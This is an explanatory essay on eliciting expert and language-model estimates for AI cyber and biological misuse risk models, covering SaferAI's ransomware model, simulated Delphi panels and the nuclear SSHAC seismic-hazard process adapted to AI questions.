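*Two companies test their models on the same 40 tasks. One reports that its model solved 25% at "pass@10", the other that its model solved 20% at "pass@1". Which model is more likely to succeed on a single attempt?*

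The correct answer is that nobody can tell. "Pass@10" means the model had ten attempts at each task and needed to succeed only once. If it solved ten of the 40 tasks, it had between 10 and 100 successes in 400 attempts, so its success rate on a single attempt is anywhere from 2.5% to 25%. People who read these reports regularly know to check how many attempts the model had. Someone who has only seen the headline figures will probably choose the first model.

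And for security:

*A company's public web server has two flaws. One has a severity score of 9.8 out of 10, and there are no known attacks using it. The other scores 6.5, and criminals are already exploiting it against similar companies. The company can fix only one today. Which should it fix, and why doesn't the score settle the matter?*

Most practitioners would fix the flaw that criminals are already using. A flaw's severity score describes how bad an attack through it could be, not how likely one is. The reason given for the choice should earn most of the marks, since anyone has a 50% chance of guessing the right flaw.

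The organisers could set a pass mark for each half of the test by giving it to people who work only in that field and taking their median score. A panellist who reaches both medians would count as knowing both fields. Someone who reaches only one could still take part as a specialist. The security questions should match the node, because a person who understands web servers may know little about malware.

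Passing wouldn't show that someone is good at estimating probabilities. The virologists who forecast the wet-laboratory trial presumably knew their subject, but their estimates were still several times too high. Asking the panellists to answer a few numerical questions with ranges would show whether their ranges are too narrow.

### Would separate specialists do worse?

No published study appears to have compared a panel of experts in both fields with a panel of separate specialists on the same questions. The workshop paper's list of research priorities includes superforecasters and simulated experts, but not this comparison.

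People with expertise in both fields should have an advantage on an interacting node because they can notice problems without another specialist's help. For example, a security specialist who hears that a model solves "hard" tasks may not think to ask how many attempts it had, and an AI researcher may not know that the number of attempts matters to an attacker who risks detection with every failure.

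Against this, there are few such people and their errors are probably more alike, which limits how much averaging can help. If n people have errors of typical size σ, and the correlation between any two people's errors is ρ, the typical error of their average is

σ × √((1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that five experts in both fields have typical errors of 10 percentage points, and that their errors have a correlation of 0.6. Their average will typically be off by about 8.2 points. The average of ten specialists in one field each, with larger errors of 15 points but a correlation of only 0.2, will be off by about 7.9. Adding more experts in both fields hardly helps, because the average of even an unlimited number would still be off by about 7.7 points.

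The result depends on the correlations, which nobody has measured. Separate specialists can also share errors, as the virologists did, and their individual errors could be much larger than 15 points if they can't understand each other's evidence.

Comparing the two panels would require questions whose answers can be checked. Jackson and colleagues mention studies that measure how much better novice hackers do at a challenge when they have an AI model. Before such a study begins, the organisers could ask both panels to forecast the success rate on each task, with and without AI, and later score the forecasts against the results. The panels should be the same size and have the same time and materials. Each person should also give an estimate before any discussion, because otherwise a split like the one between Groups A and B could decide the result. With perhaps six people on each panel, one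 study wouldn't be enough, but even a few rounds would provide better evidence than there is now.

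## A ransomware risk model that answers the question in stages

The Cybench pilot asked its panel about only one node. In December 2025, SaferAI published nine complete models of cyberattacks, ranging from invoice fraud by an amateur to espionage by a leading state, and had a human panel estimate the AI uplift in one of them. The panel members estimated what would follow if an AI model could solve a given benchmark task, so they didn't have to predict how good AI would become. This is a version of sequential conditioning in which a benchmark score replaces the AI expert.

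### A baseline, a benchmark and five levels

The panel's model covers a ransomware attack in which a criminal group of about ten people, with around $1 million to spend, breaks into a company of 75 to 250 employees through its website, copies and encrypts its data, and demands money. SaferAI split the attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts what attackers do into 14 objectives, such as getting into a network or moving around inside it. An objective became a node in the model only if failing at it would stop the attack.

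SaferAI first gave every node a baseline value, for a world in which AI is no real help to attackers. In the ransomware baseline, ten criminal groups each make 200 attempts per year. The figures come from police and government reports, security companies and past cases, mostly from the previous two or three years. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* argues that AI can't have affected these data much, since in May 2024 a leading model, GPT-4o, solved only 12.5% of the Cybench tasks.

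One security expert reviewed each baseline. To test whether a reviewer would notice mistakes, Murray and colleagues falsified three of the twelve probabilities in a model, along with the reasons given for them, and sent it to an expert without telling him. He objected to all three. This is reassuring about large errors, but a reviewer who sees a finished number may still be drawn towards it when it is only somewhat wrong.

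SaferAI then chose a benchmark to indicate AI capability at each node, keeping two of the more than 20 it considered. It used Cybench for nodes that involve cryptography or creative use of tools, and *BountyBench*, a set of 40 real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards, for nodes that involve breaking into working systems. Neither tests social engineering (tricking people), so the models have to estimate an AI system's skill at deception from its skill at technical puzzles.

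The last stage was to estimate the nodes again at five levels of AI capability, represented by benchmark tasks of increasing difficulty. SaferAI left out nodes with a baseline probability of 85% or more, because AI could hardly raise those probabilities. With these estimates, a modeller can test a new AI system on the benchmarks, find its level and look up the estimated risk without reconvening the panel.

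### Nine experts, fifty estimates each

SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They followed the IDEA protocol, working in their own time except for an online discussion. This one model took eight weeks and cost about $10,000.

The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of criminal groups or the size of the damage, than about probabilities. Disagreement about quantities also grew as the benchmark tasks got harder, while disagreement about probabilities stayed about the same. Part of this difference arises because a probability can't exceed 100%, while the number of attackers has no obvious upper limit.

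The panel's final medians for the hardest level, which *Scalable Delphi* reproduces, were 30 groups and 400 attempts per group. That is 12,000 attempts a year, compared with 2,000 in the baseline, so the predicted damage would rise sixfold even if AI didn't make any attempt more likely to succeed. A panel chosen for its technical knowledge of attacks may not be the best judge of how many people will take up ransomware, which is partly a question for criminologists or economists.

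SaferAI also checked whether experts were less sure of their estimates when they disagreed with the group. For each expert, it calculated the correlation between how far their best guesses were from the group's average and how wide their ranges were. An expert who knows that the others have equally good information should widen their range when they are far from the rest. The correlations went from 0.08 to 0.8 and averaged 0.38, so some experts did this and others hardly did. These correlations don't measure accuracy, because the whole group could be wrong.

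Two sets of answers looked like mistakes. One expert gave a value three times lower than the baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account. Another gave the same estimate at all five levels of a node, which would mean that solving the hardest task made no more difference than solving the easiest.

Either answer could be sincere, though. Someone who thinks the baseline is far too high might give a lower number, and someone who thinks a benchmark is irrelevant to a node should give the same answer at every level. Some of SaferAI's experts complained that the tasks had little to do with the step they were estimating. The written reasons should settle these cases, but according to *Scalable Delphi*, the experts left 13% of them blank. An organiser could catch the problem earlier with a form that asks for an explanation whenever an answer falls below the baseline or stays the same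 across levels.

The estimates rose more steeply with BountyBench scores than with Cybench scores. BountyBench may be the better indicator of what helps an attacker, or its five tasks may simply cover a wider range of difficulty, so that each step up represents a bigger improvement in the AI system.

### The formula and its condition

The formula that split epidemic risk into two cases, with and without a capability, extends to an average over any number of levels:

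P(success) = Σ P(c) × P(success | c)

Here c is a capability level, and Σ means adding up the results for all levels. An AI expert supplies P(c), the probability of each level, and a domain expert supplies P(success | c), the chance that the attack succeeds at that level. With three levels and invented numbers:

| Capability level | AI expert: P(c) | Domain expert: P(success given c) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
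| Low | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| Middle | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.035 |
| High | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.045 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.105 |

The attack has a 10.5% chance of success. Nearly half of that comes from the high level, although the AI expert thinks that level is the least likely.

Suppose the domain expert misunderstands "middle" and pictures the kind of system the AI expert would call "high". The answer for the middle level becomes 0.30 instead of 0.10, and its product rises to 0.105. The total is then 0.025 + 0.105 + 0.045 = 0.175, which is two-thirds higher than before, and the modeller could not detect the mistake from the numbers.

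Naming a benchmark task instead of writing "middle" makes this mistake less likely, because both experts can look up the task. But two AI systems at the same level may still differ in ways that matter to an attacker, such as how long they can work without supervision. Suppose an attack succeeds 16% of the time with middle-level systems that can work alone for hours, and 4% of the time with those that need constant direction. A domain expert who guesses that half of such systems are of each kind will answer 10%. If the AI expert knows that nine in ten can work alone, the right answer is 0.9 × 16% + 0.1 × 4%, or 14.8%, and the total rises from 10.5% to about 12.2%.

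The domain expert's answer therefore contained a guess about AI. The staged method is valid only if c contains everything about the AI system that affects success. In symbols, for any further detail d about the system:

P(success | c, d) = P(success | c)

If this holds, learning more about the system wouldn't change the domain expert's answer, so it doesn't matter that they know little about AI. If it fails, the formula is unreliable when the numbers come from two people, but it still works for one person who knows both fields and gives both sets of numbers, because that person can average over the missing details correctly.

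SaferAI's levels don't meet the condition, because the hardest task a system can solve is weak evidence of what the system costs to run or how well an inexperienced criminal can direct it. Murray and colleagues sensibly ask the experts to infer what broader capabilities a system at each level would have, but this puts a question about AI back into the second stage. That is one reason why SaferAI still wanted experts in both fields, even though its method divides the question into stages.

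Adding more information to c would help, but it quickly increases the number of estimates needed. SaferAI ties each node to one benchmark with five levels. If it used both benchmarks, each node would have 25 combinations of levels, and an expert with ten nodes would have to give 250 estimates instead of 50. SaferAI suggests eliciting estimates only for the combinations of scores that are likely to matter, or grouping several scores into one underlying capability.

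### Where to take the average

The AI expert's probabilities may describe uncertainty about a single future, in which all attackers end up with low, middle or high capability, or they may describe a mixture, in which half the attackers use weak systems and 15% use strong ones. Both readings give an average of 10.5 successes in 100 attempts. But under the first, the true expectation is 5, 10 or 30, and nobody yet knows which, while under the second it is close to 10 or 11. The difference matters to anyone who needs to prepare for a bad year. SaferAI's statistical network accepts either kind of probability, although its published results fix capability at chosen levels, such as that of the best systems of October 2025.

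Because one AI system affects many nodes at once, the modeller should work out the whole model at each level and average only at the end. Suppose that attackers make 100, 150 and 400 attempts a year at the low, middle and high levels, with the same chances of success as before. The expected numbers of successful attacks are 5, 15 and 120, and their average, weighted by the AI expert's probabilities, is about 26. Averaging each node separately gives 162.5 attempts and a 10.5% chance of success, or only about 17 successful attacks. The second result is lower because it leaves out the link between the two nodes, which is that attackers make the most attempts in the years with the best AI systems.

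### Many small questions or one large one

After SaferAI presented the models online, a commenter questioned whether splitting the estimate into so many parts was worth it. They suspected that experts would do better if they were shown an AI model, told everything it could do and asked directly for the yearly damage. Multiplying the nodes together could miss effects that dominate the outcome. If attacks become very profitable, for example, many more people will start attacking. If losses mount, companies will spend more on defence and governments may step in, and defenders can use the same AI systems to find their own flaws before attackers do. Experts can account for these effects when they estimate the total, but not when they estimate a single step of one attack.

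Jakub Kryś, one of the models' co-authors, replied that experts in SaferAI's workshops had found narrow questions easier to reason about, though they still often interpreted the same question differently. He worried that if SaferAI asked only about total damage, each expert would have a different scenario in mind, and nobody could tell whether they disagreed about the facts or were answering different questions. Narrow estimates also show where the risk comes from, so a defender can see which step to strengthen. He cited a standard textbook on elicitation, which refers to studies from 1988, 1994 and 1996 that supported breaking questions up. He acknowledged that the studies were old and might not apply to this kind of model.

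Kryś had also mentioned that experts reach consensus more easily on narrow questions. The commenter thought this was a bad reason to prefer them. If experts agree on every step but still disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the steps fit together, and the organisers have already settled that by choosing the model. The result then looks more certain than it is. This seems right, and it applies even more to a panel drawn from several fields, since specialists may agree on each step because they defer to whoever knows it best.

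Kryś agreed that fixed models, which leave out how attackers and defenders react, were probably the biggest weakness for now, but he doubted that experts would account for these reactions any better in their heads. He also said it wasn't clear whether the accuracy gained on narrow questions remains once the answers are multiplied through a simplified model. SaferAI would like to use both methods and compare them, but so far lacks the time and the money to pay the experts.

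To answer the direct question about the total damage from a new AI model, one person has to understand AI, attackers, defenders and the economics of crime, and very few people understand all four. Providing a full description of the AI model, as the commenter suggested, helps only with the first. The narrow questions, however, cannot reveal what the risk model leaves out. The same person can also answer the two kinds of question differently, as the Soviet weapons scientist did when asked about anthrax.

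The difference between the model's estimate and the experts' direct estimate is useful. Suppose a panel's narrow estimates imply six times as many attempts and twice the chance of success, so that damage rises twelvefold, but the same people, asked directly, expect it to rise fourfold. The organisers can then ask what would limit the damage. If several experts say companies would repair flaws faster, the model lacks a node for defence. If nobody can name anything, the fourfold answer may just reflect a reluctance to give large numbers. The organisers should collect the direct estimate before the experts have spent weeks thinking in terms of the model's steps.

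### Language models as substitute experts

For the eight models without a human panel, SaferAI used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, partly because experts in both fields are scarce. It gave the language model five "personas", descriptions of imaginary security experts with different backgrounds, and collected one set of estimates from each. A human expert then checked the results for implausible values.

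Both the human panel and the simulated one estimated the ransomware model, so their estimates can be compared. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities were often lower, by as much as 70%. These differences compound, since halving the number of groups, the attempts and the damage per attack reduces the total to an eighth. In some cases, the human panel expected an increase in total damage more than ten times larger than the simulated panel did.

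The simulated experts also gave some odd answers. They were told that the AI system could solve every task up to the stated one, so a harder task should never mean less help for the attacker, but their estimates sometimes fell as the task got harder. In two of the nine models, ransomware against large companies and state espionage, the AI systems of 2025 appeared to reduce the total risk.

SaferAI attributes this partly to the simulated experts' reasoning that clumsy AI tools would hinder attackers, and partly to the shape of their ranges. The shape alone can produce this result. Suppose, as an invented example, that the baseline gives a 90% chance of 10 attacks a year and a 10% chance of 200, so the average is 29. A simulated expert who thinks AI changes nothing might answer "about 10", with a narrow range. The average then falls from 29 to about 10 because the answer leaves out the small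 chance of 200 attacks, and the model shows AI reducing risk.

*Scalable Delphi* is a more thorough test of the idea. Its panels of five personas go through the rounds of a Delphi study. Rerunning the ransomware study this way took about eleven minutes and cost $11 with GPT-5.1, or $76 with Claude Opus 4.1. (Mario Fritz, one of the paper's two authors, also co-authored SaferAI's cyber models, so the two projects aren't fully independent.)

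The paper's main result comes from benchmark scores, whose true values are known. For each of three cybersecurity benchmarks, the researchers hid each score in turn, gave the panel the other scores and descriptions of the AI systems, and asked it to estimate the hidden one. With GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the correlation between estimates and true scores was between 0.91 and 0.98, and the typical error was about five percentage points. Guessing the average of the remaining scores gave errors of 12 to 20 points.

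Memory doesn't seem to explain the result. When asked to recall Cybench scores without any context, the models made errors about three to four times larger. But the panels did rely on the names of the systems and the benchmark. When these were removed, the correlations fell to 0.30 or below, and two of the three were negative.

The correlation for BountyBench also makes the panels look somewhat better than they are. The benchmark scores detecting, exploiting and repairing flaws separately, and AI systems are much better at repairing than at detecting. Anyone who knows this can get a correlation of 0.79 by giving every system the average score for each type of task. Within a single type of task, the panels' correlation was 0.71, which is still good but less striking than the overall 0.95 to 0.97.

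### Why benchmark accuracy isn't enough

A hidden benchmark score is unusually easy to estimate because the panel sees results for similar systems on the same tasks, and the missing score usually lies among them. There are no comparable cases for estimating the yearly number of ransomware attempts given a much better AI system. On one of the three benchmarks, too, the panels made their largest error when the hidden system was better than every system they had seen.

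Benchmarks also leave out most of what determines harm, such as whether victims pay, how police respond and how many people decide to become criminals, so an estimator could predict every score perfectly without knowing anything about these factors.

The two language models in *Scalable Delphi* had almost the same correlation on Cybench, 0.97 for GPT-5.1 and 0.98 for Claude Opus 4.1, but their final medians for ransomware at the hardest level were far apart. Similar results on the benchmark test therefore don't guarantee similar risk estimates. The last row of the table is the product of the two rows above it.

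| | Baseline | Human panel | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |
| Attempts per year | 2,000 | 12,000 | 8,370 | 157,500 |

The two simulated panels' estimates of the number of attempts differ by a factor of almost 19, so at least one must be badly wrong. Neither the benchmark test nor the panels' written reasons indicate which. Both panels mention the same limits on attackers, such as law enforcement and a crowded market, but derive very different numbers from them.

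*Scalable Delphi* treats accuracy on benchmarks as a necessary condition, which means that failing would rule an estimator out but passing doesn't prove it reliable. It counts agreement with human panels as further support, though this is limited too, because human experts can be wrong together and don't always agree with each other. When the researchers repeated the Cybench pilot, GPT-5.1's estimates were on average within 5 points of those from the pilot's more worried group. The two human groups were almost 17 points apart, so a simulated panel could hardly have matched both.

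One disagreement over ransomware came from the wording of a question. According to the experts' worksheet, 30% of victims pay a ransom and the average payment is $550,000, but the question was about the average ransom across all successful attacks. The human panel started from $550,000, while four of the five personas in each simulated panel multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000. After the researchers reworded the question to cover only victims who pay, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6% of the human median at every level.

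Taken literally, an average across all successful attacks includes the victims who pay nothing, so $165,000 is at least as natural a reading, and the language models didn't necessarily misread the question. The risk model needs this figure unless it multiplies by the payment rate elsewhere, in which case it needs the average among victims who pay. Using the wrong one would cause an error of more than a factor of three, whether the estimate came from humans or language models.

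The discussion round made the problem worse for Claude Opus 4.1. One persona had started from $550,000 and first answered $575,000. After the discussion round showed that this was well above the other answers, the persona cut its answer to $275,000, which fits neither reading of the question. A human expert might have done the same, but someone on a human panel might at least ask what the question means.

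Five simulated personas are also not equivalent to five experts. In the first round of the ransomware study, different personas on the same language model differed by 2.4 percentage points on average, while the same persona on two different models differed by 4.8. After the discussion, the personas were only 0.5 points apart, but the models still differed by 4.4. When the researchers replaced the specialists in the repeat of the Cybench pilot with five identical superforecasters, the panel's averages moved by only two or three points. Telling a language model that it is a malware specialist or an AI researcher evidently doesn't give it that person's knowledge, so a modeller can't use a simulated panel to find out whether a real one should include both kinds of expert. A modeller who uses simulated experts should run several different language models and treat the gap between their estimates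 as a lower bound on the uncertainty.

For now, simulated panels are probably most useful before the human experts arrive. For $11 a run, an organiser can try out a questionnaire, read the reasoning and find questions with two plausible readings, as happened with the ransom question. Testing the estimates' accuracy requires real outcomes, so language models could join the human forecasters in predicting the results of the next trial of novices.

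## Nuclear seismic hazard studies, where specialists inform and evaluators estimate

SaferAI's panel knew each AI system only by the hardest benchmark task it could solve. By contrast, organisers of seismic hazard studies for nuclear plants bring in specialists, who present data or argue for their theories. A separate team questions the specialists and then decides on the probabilities. This is the most developed version of the briefing design, and it grew out of a disagreement between two large studies.

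### Same plants, different hazards

A probabilistic seismic hazard analysis estimates how likely the ground at a site is to shake harder than a given level in a given period. One of its two main inputs describes where and how often earthquakes happen and how large they are. The other describes how strongly an earthquake of a given size shakes the ground at a given distance. Data on both are limited, so analysts depend on expert judgment.

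In the 1980s, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) each analyzed the seismic hazard at nuclear plants in the eastern United States and got significantly different results for the same plants. Experts can disagree even about a narrow question. *Implementation of the SSHAC Guidelines for Level 3 and 4 PSHAs* (Hanks, Abrahamson and colleagues, 2009) gives the example of the typical peak acceleration 10 km from a magnitude 6.5 earthquake. Experts use different models to estimate it and get different numbers.

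The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the Department of Energy and EPRI then paid for a seven-member Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), which worked on the problem for four years. Its report, *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997), concludes above all that such differences come from procedure rather than technical matters. According to Hanks and colleagues, the two studies had elicited and combined their experts' judgments differently.

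The procedure for handling experts' estimates can greatly affect the result. Suppose five experts put the yearly chance of damaging shaking at 1, 2, 2, 3 and 42 in 100,000. Organisers who take the average report 10 in 100,000, while those who take the median report 2. Others might ask the fifth expert to defend his estimate in front of the group, and could find that he misread the question or that he knows something the others don't.

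SSHAC's remedy was to have the experts interact, learning from the data and from each other before they estimated anything. Conventional elicitation emphasises the experts' independence and assumes that they can already answer the questions. SSHAC's approach suits a cross-domain node better, because hardly anyone arrives knowing both domains.

After the 2011 Fukushima disaster, the NRC asked the owners of all operating nuclear plants in the United States to re-evaluate their plants' seismic hazard, and the owners used SSHAC studies to do it. Switzerland, South Africa, Spain and Japan have also used the method, and Canada has used it for dams.

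### Who presents, who argues and who decides

The current definitions of the roles come from NRC's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (2018).

Resource experts explain their data impartially. They can also describe a model as long as they don't recommend it, but they don't say what their data mean for the hazard estimate.

A proponent expert argues for a particular model, method or value, often their own, and defends it under questioning. The organisers should invite proponents of rival models, including controversial ones. Proponents have no say in how much weight their models receive.

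Evaluator experts assess all of this evidence and build the hazard model. They have to be as critical of their own published work as of anyone else's. In most studies they form a technical integration team, whose members are called technical integrators. The team's lead runs the workshops and has to remove any member who won't stop favouring one side.

A technical facilitator/integrator appears only in the most elaborate studies, where the evaluators work separately. This person makes the evaluators challenge each other and then combines the results, but doesn't evaluate the evidence.

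The participatory peer review panel follows the study from the first plan to the final report, because reviewers who see only the finished work may find an omission that requires redoing almost everything. The panel checks both the technical work and the process. Its members are supposed to judge whether the team has justified the model, not whether they agree with it.

One person can switch roles if everyone present knows about it. An evaluator might spend a session as the proponent of their own model and then go back to being impartial. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission reports that people who did this have pointed out weaknesses in their own models, and some suggested that the team not use them. In more recent guidance on elicitation in other fields, however, the commission warns that switching completely is difficult, both psychologically and socially. An AI study would probably face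 this problem often, since the few people who know both fields would be wanted for several roles.

### A Level 3 study from start to finish

SSHAC studies come in four levels, and Level 3 is the lowest that requires workshops. The organisers first write a project plan. The review panel checks the plan and the choice of evaluators. The organisers also start a database that every evaluator can use. A hazard analyst runs early calculations to find which questions affect the result most. The analyst should show these results relative to a reference case, without the actual levels of shaking, so that nobody becomes attached to a number before seeing the evidence.

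The first workshop covers the most important issues and the available data. Resource experts present their data, and the evaluators look for gaps, some of which the project may fill by collecting more. In the second workshop, proponents of rival models debate each other and answer the evaluators' questions.

The team then builds its model in a series of working meetings while a member of the review panel watches. The model is usually a logic tree. Each fork is a question with several possible answers, and the team gives each answer a weight, with the weights at a fork adding up to 1. A path through the tree is one complete set of assumptions, and its weight is the product of the weights along it. The team must explain every weight and why it left out any model that other experts use.

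The NRC advises the team not to write up its preliminary model in detail. People who have spent weeks justifying a number in writing may be reluctant to change it.

At the third workshop, the team presents the preliminary model and calculations showing which forks contribute most to the uncertainty. The review panel questions the team directly. The team then revises the model in at least one more meeting and explains the final version to the panel before anyone runs the final calculations. The report must include enough detail for an outsider to reproduce the results. The panel reviews the draft and ends the study with a letter stating whether the team followed the process and justified its technical judgments.

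Levels 1 and 2 have the same basic parts on a smaller scale. At Level 1, a small team reviews the literature and at least two reviewers follow its work. Level 2 adds conversations with outside experts, perhaps by phone, and a round of feedback on a preliminary model. Cost and effort increase most from Level 2 to Level 3.

Level 4 has the same workshops as Level 3, but each evaluator or small team of evaluators builds a separate logic tree and defends it in meetings with the technical facilitator/integrator, who then combines the trees. Differences between evaluators are therefore preserved for longer than at Level 3, where the evaluators have to settle on one set of weights. The NRC generally considers that the two levels give a regulator equivalent confidence.

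### What the final distribution represents

The evaluators are supposed to represent "the center, body, and range of technically defensible interpretations". The centre is the best estimate, the range runs from the lowest defensible value to the highest, and the body is the shape of the distribution in between.

The stated aim in 1997 was to represent the interpretations that the wider informed technical community would have if it conducted the study itself, which could sound like a poll of the field. The newer wording makes it clearer that evidence should determine how much weight a view gets, regardless of how many people hold it.

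It also means that the evaluators should leave out a model they consider indefensible. NRC warns against including one with a very small weight just to appear inclusive, because even a small weight can change the result a lot. If a model with a weight of 1% predicts 500 times the risk that the others do, the weighted average becomes 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 500, or about six times what it would be without that model.

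The range can also be too narrow, partly because the published models may not cover every possibility. The evaluators can add their own models to fill the gaps.

The organisation that pays for the study owns the report, but the evaluators have what NRC calls intellectual ownership of the model, so they must be able to defend it. Resource and proponent experts are responsible only for what they presented. A proponent therefore can't veto a low weight, and an evaluator can't defend a number by saying that a specialist supplied it. This would be demanding in a study of AI and biology, because the machine learning members of the team would have to defend estimates about laboratory work, and the biologists estimates about AI.

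### The same roles for a novice at the bench

Suppose a modeller wants to know how many of 100 novices would assemble pieces of DNA correctly within eight weeks, using a newer AI system than those in the 2025 trial. In that trial, 16% of the AI group managed it. An organiser could fill the SSHAC roles like this:

| Role | Who could fill it | What they shouldn't do |
|---|---|---|
| Resource experts | The trial's organisers, people who teach beginners in laboratories, and evaluators who have tested the newer system | Say what success rate they expect |
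| Proponent experts | A scholar who thinks hands-on skill is the main barrier, a biologist who thinks better advice would remove most of it, and a forecaster who extrapolates from benchmark scores | Influence the weights |
| Technical integrators | Two bench biologists, two machine learning evaluators, an expert in both fields and a superforecaster | Speak for their own field |
| Peer reviewers | A virologist, a machine learning researcher, a specialist in human trials and someone who has worked on a SSHAC study | Suggest their own number |

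Employees of the company that built the AI system could be resource experts but shouldn't be integrators. The seismic guidelines are more lenient. They require people to disclose possible conflicts of interest but don't automatically exclude those who have them.

The first workshop would cover the evidence. The trial's organisers would present the success rates, chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks, and the AI evaluators would explain how often the newer system gives a workable plan when the question is badly written. The integrators could then ask questions. One who asked what participants did with their DNA components might have discovered that many had requested the right ones but used the wrong ones, which only the later reanalysis of the notebooks showed.

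In the second workshop, the first proponent would argue that most novices fail because they lack manual skill, and the second that they fail because they plan poorly. The forecaster would have to explain why benchmark scores should predict how people perform in the lab. The integrators would ask each of them for an expected success rate and the result that would change their mind.

The integrators could then build a logic tree with two forks. The first is how many of the 100 novices get a workable plan from the newer system, and the second is how many people with a workable plan succeed at the bench. In the 2025 trial, the corresponding figures were 29 out of 77 and 41%. With invented weights, the tree might look like this:

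| Novices with a workable plan | Success rate at the bench | Successes out of 100 | Weight of the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40% | 20 | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 |
| 50 | 20% | 10 | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 |
| 80 | 40% | 32 | 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 |
| 80 | 20% | 16 | 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 |

The weighted average is about 18 successes, with a range of 10 to 32. A real tree would have more forks and a range of values at the end of each path.

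The weights at the second fork depend on the answer at the first. If a better system gives a plan to 80 novices instead of 50, the extra 30 are probably less careful on average, so the integrators put more weight on the lower bench rate. Here the same team decides on both sets of weights, whereas separate groups of AI experts and biologists could easily miss this connection because neither would see both questions.

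At the third workshop, the integrators would show the reviewers which fork affects the average more. Knowing the bench rate would put the average at either about 26 or about 14 successes, a difference of 12. Knowing how many novices would get a workable plan would put it at either 15 or about 21, a difference of only 6. With these weights, another experiment on bench skills would be more useful than another test of the AI system. The reviewers might also ask why no path has fewer than ten successes, given that the experts consulted before the 2025 trial had badly overestimated novices.

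### Where the analogy is weak

All the evaluators in a seismic study work from the same database, but much of the best evidence about AI systems is confidential. Even if the integrators and the review panel could all see it, outsiders couldn't reproduce the result, and reproducibility is one of the basic requirements of a SSHAC study.

Seismology is also a more mature field. Its proponents usually bring published models that predict the same quantities, so evaluators can compare them directly and sometimes test them against recorded earthquakes. People who disagree about tacit knowledge often haven't turned their views into success rates. An organiser would have to help them do that before the second workshop, or the integrators would end up inventing the numbers for both sides. Because there has been only one large trial, the existing views might also leave out possibilities that a longer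 debate would have raised.

The difference in how fast faults and AI systems change is harder to deal with. Seismologists can spend years on a study because faults change very slowly, and the NRC presents longer-lasting results as a benefit of the higher study levels. AI developers release new models so often that a Level 3 study of a particular system could easily be out of date before the reviewers signed their letter.

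The rules for updating seismic studies offer a partial solution. When new evidence appears, a small team first carries out a Level 1 study and compares its results with the existing ones. If new earthquake records affect only the model of where earthquakes happen, the team can revise that part with a Level 2 study and keep the rest. In the DNA example, a new AI system would mainly affect the first fork. An organiser could run one thorough study to build the tree and estimate the bench rates, then have a small team revise the first fork for each new system. The team would also need to recheck the weights at the second fork each time, because they depend on who gets a workable plan. The organiser would need to replace the whole tree if the system started to help in a different way, such as by watching the novice work on live video.

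AI researchers can check some of their estimates more easily than seismologists can. Nuclear plants have to withstand shaking that might occur only once in 10,000 years, so nobody can wait to see whether the estimate was right. But a trial can measure how many novices assemble DNA in eight weeks. The integrators could record their distribution before the next trial and compare it with the result, which would also show whether the workshops had made them more accurate than people who had only read the documents.

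### Cost, discretion and disputed results

Level 3 and 4 studies are expensive. The project manager needs to work on one at least half-time, and the integrators have to attend every workshop and all of their team's working meetings. By 2009, Hanks and colleagues were discussing how to make Level 4 studies cheaper and faster. The usual defence is that a thorough study saves money later, because regulators can review it faster, opponents find less to challenge and the owner rarely has to repeat it. That makes sense for a plant that will stand on the same ground for decades, but it is less convincing for an AI system that its developer may replace within the year, unless most of the model can be reused.

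Another objection is that a handful of integrators decide on the weights, so the result depends on who they are. To guard against this, SSHAC requires the integrators to explain their choices in writing, listen to rival proponents and defend the model to reviewers. At Level 4, several evaluators also build their own models, which makes it harder for one person's opinion to dominate. But the reviewers judge the reasons for the weights, not the weights in detail. If the integrators give good reasons for a weight of 0.7, the reviewers should accept it, even if they could have accepted equally good reasons for 0.4. Reporting how the result changes with different weights would help readers more than further justification.

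The process also can't guarantee that people will accept the answer. PEGASOS, a 2004 Level 4 study of Swiss nuclear sites, had four teams of evaluators for the earthquake sources and five experts on ground motion, according to NRC's *Practical Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Level 3 and 4 Hazard Studies* (2012), but critics still disputed its results. NRC's general position is that a regulator can accept, accept with exceptions or reject even a study that follows every rule, although rejection would be very unusual.

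Such disputes are hard to settle because nobody can check the distribution. NRC says that no quantitative test can prove that a study has captured the centre, body and range, and that if such a test existed, nobody would need the study. Hanks and colleagues likewise criticised the original guidelines for offering no measure of whether a study had reached this goal or even could. The only evidence that a study has succeeded is that the team followed the process and the reviewers were satisfied.

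This is a reasonable reply when nothing better exists, but it means the main benefit claimed for the higher levels is more confidence, not a measured improvement in accuracy. A team of integrators drawn from the people who forecast the 2025 trial could have held three workshops, documented everything and still produced a well-justified distribution that was too high. The workshops would have helped only if someone had brought evidence of how beginners do without a teacher and the integrators had revised their views in response.

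### Guidance for other fields

In 2024, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission adapted SSHAC for fields without their own elicitation guidance. It kept the workshops, defined roles and continuous peer review, but replaced the four levels with ten steps that organisers can scale to the question's complexity and importance.

The three pilot projects show how small a study can be. One, about electrical cables damaged by fire, had three resource experts, four proponents, four integrators and three peer reviewers, and held all three workshops. The valve study that had trouble finding the right expertise was much smaller. Six specialists served as both resource experts and proponents, video interviews replaced the first workshop, and there was one group meeting to collect the estimates. It had no formal peer reviewer, though a member of NRC's staff filled that role. A study of this size would be more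 realistic for most AI nodes, but the valve study lost SSHAC's distinctive separation of roles because the people who supplied the evidence also made the estimates.

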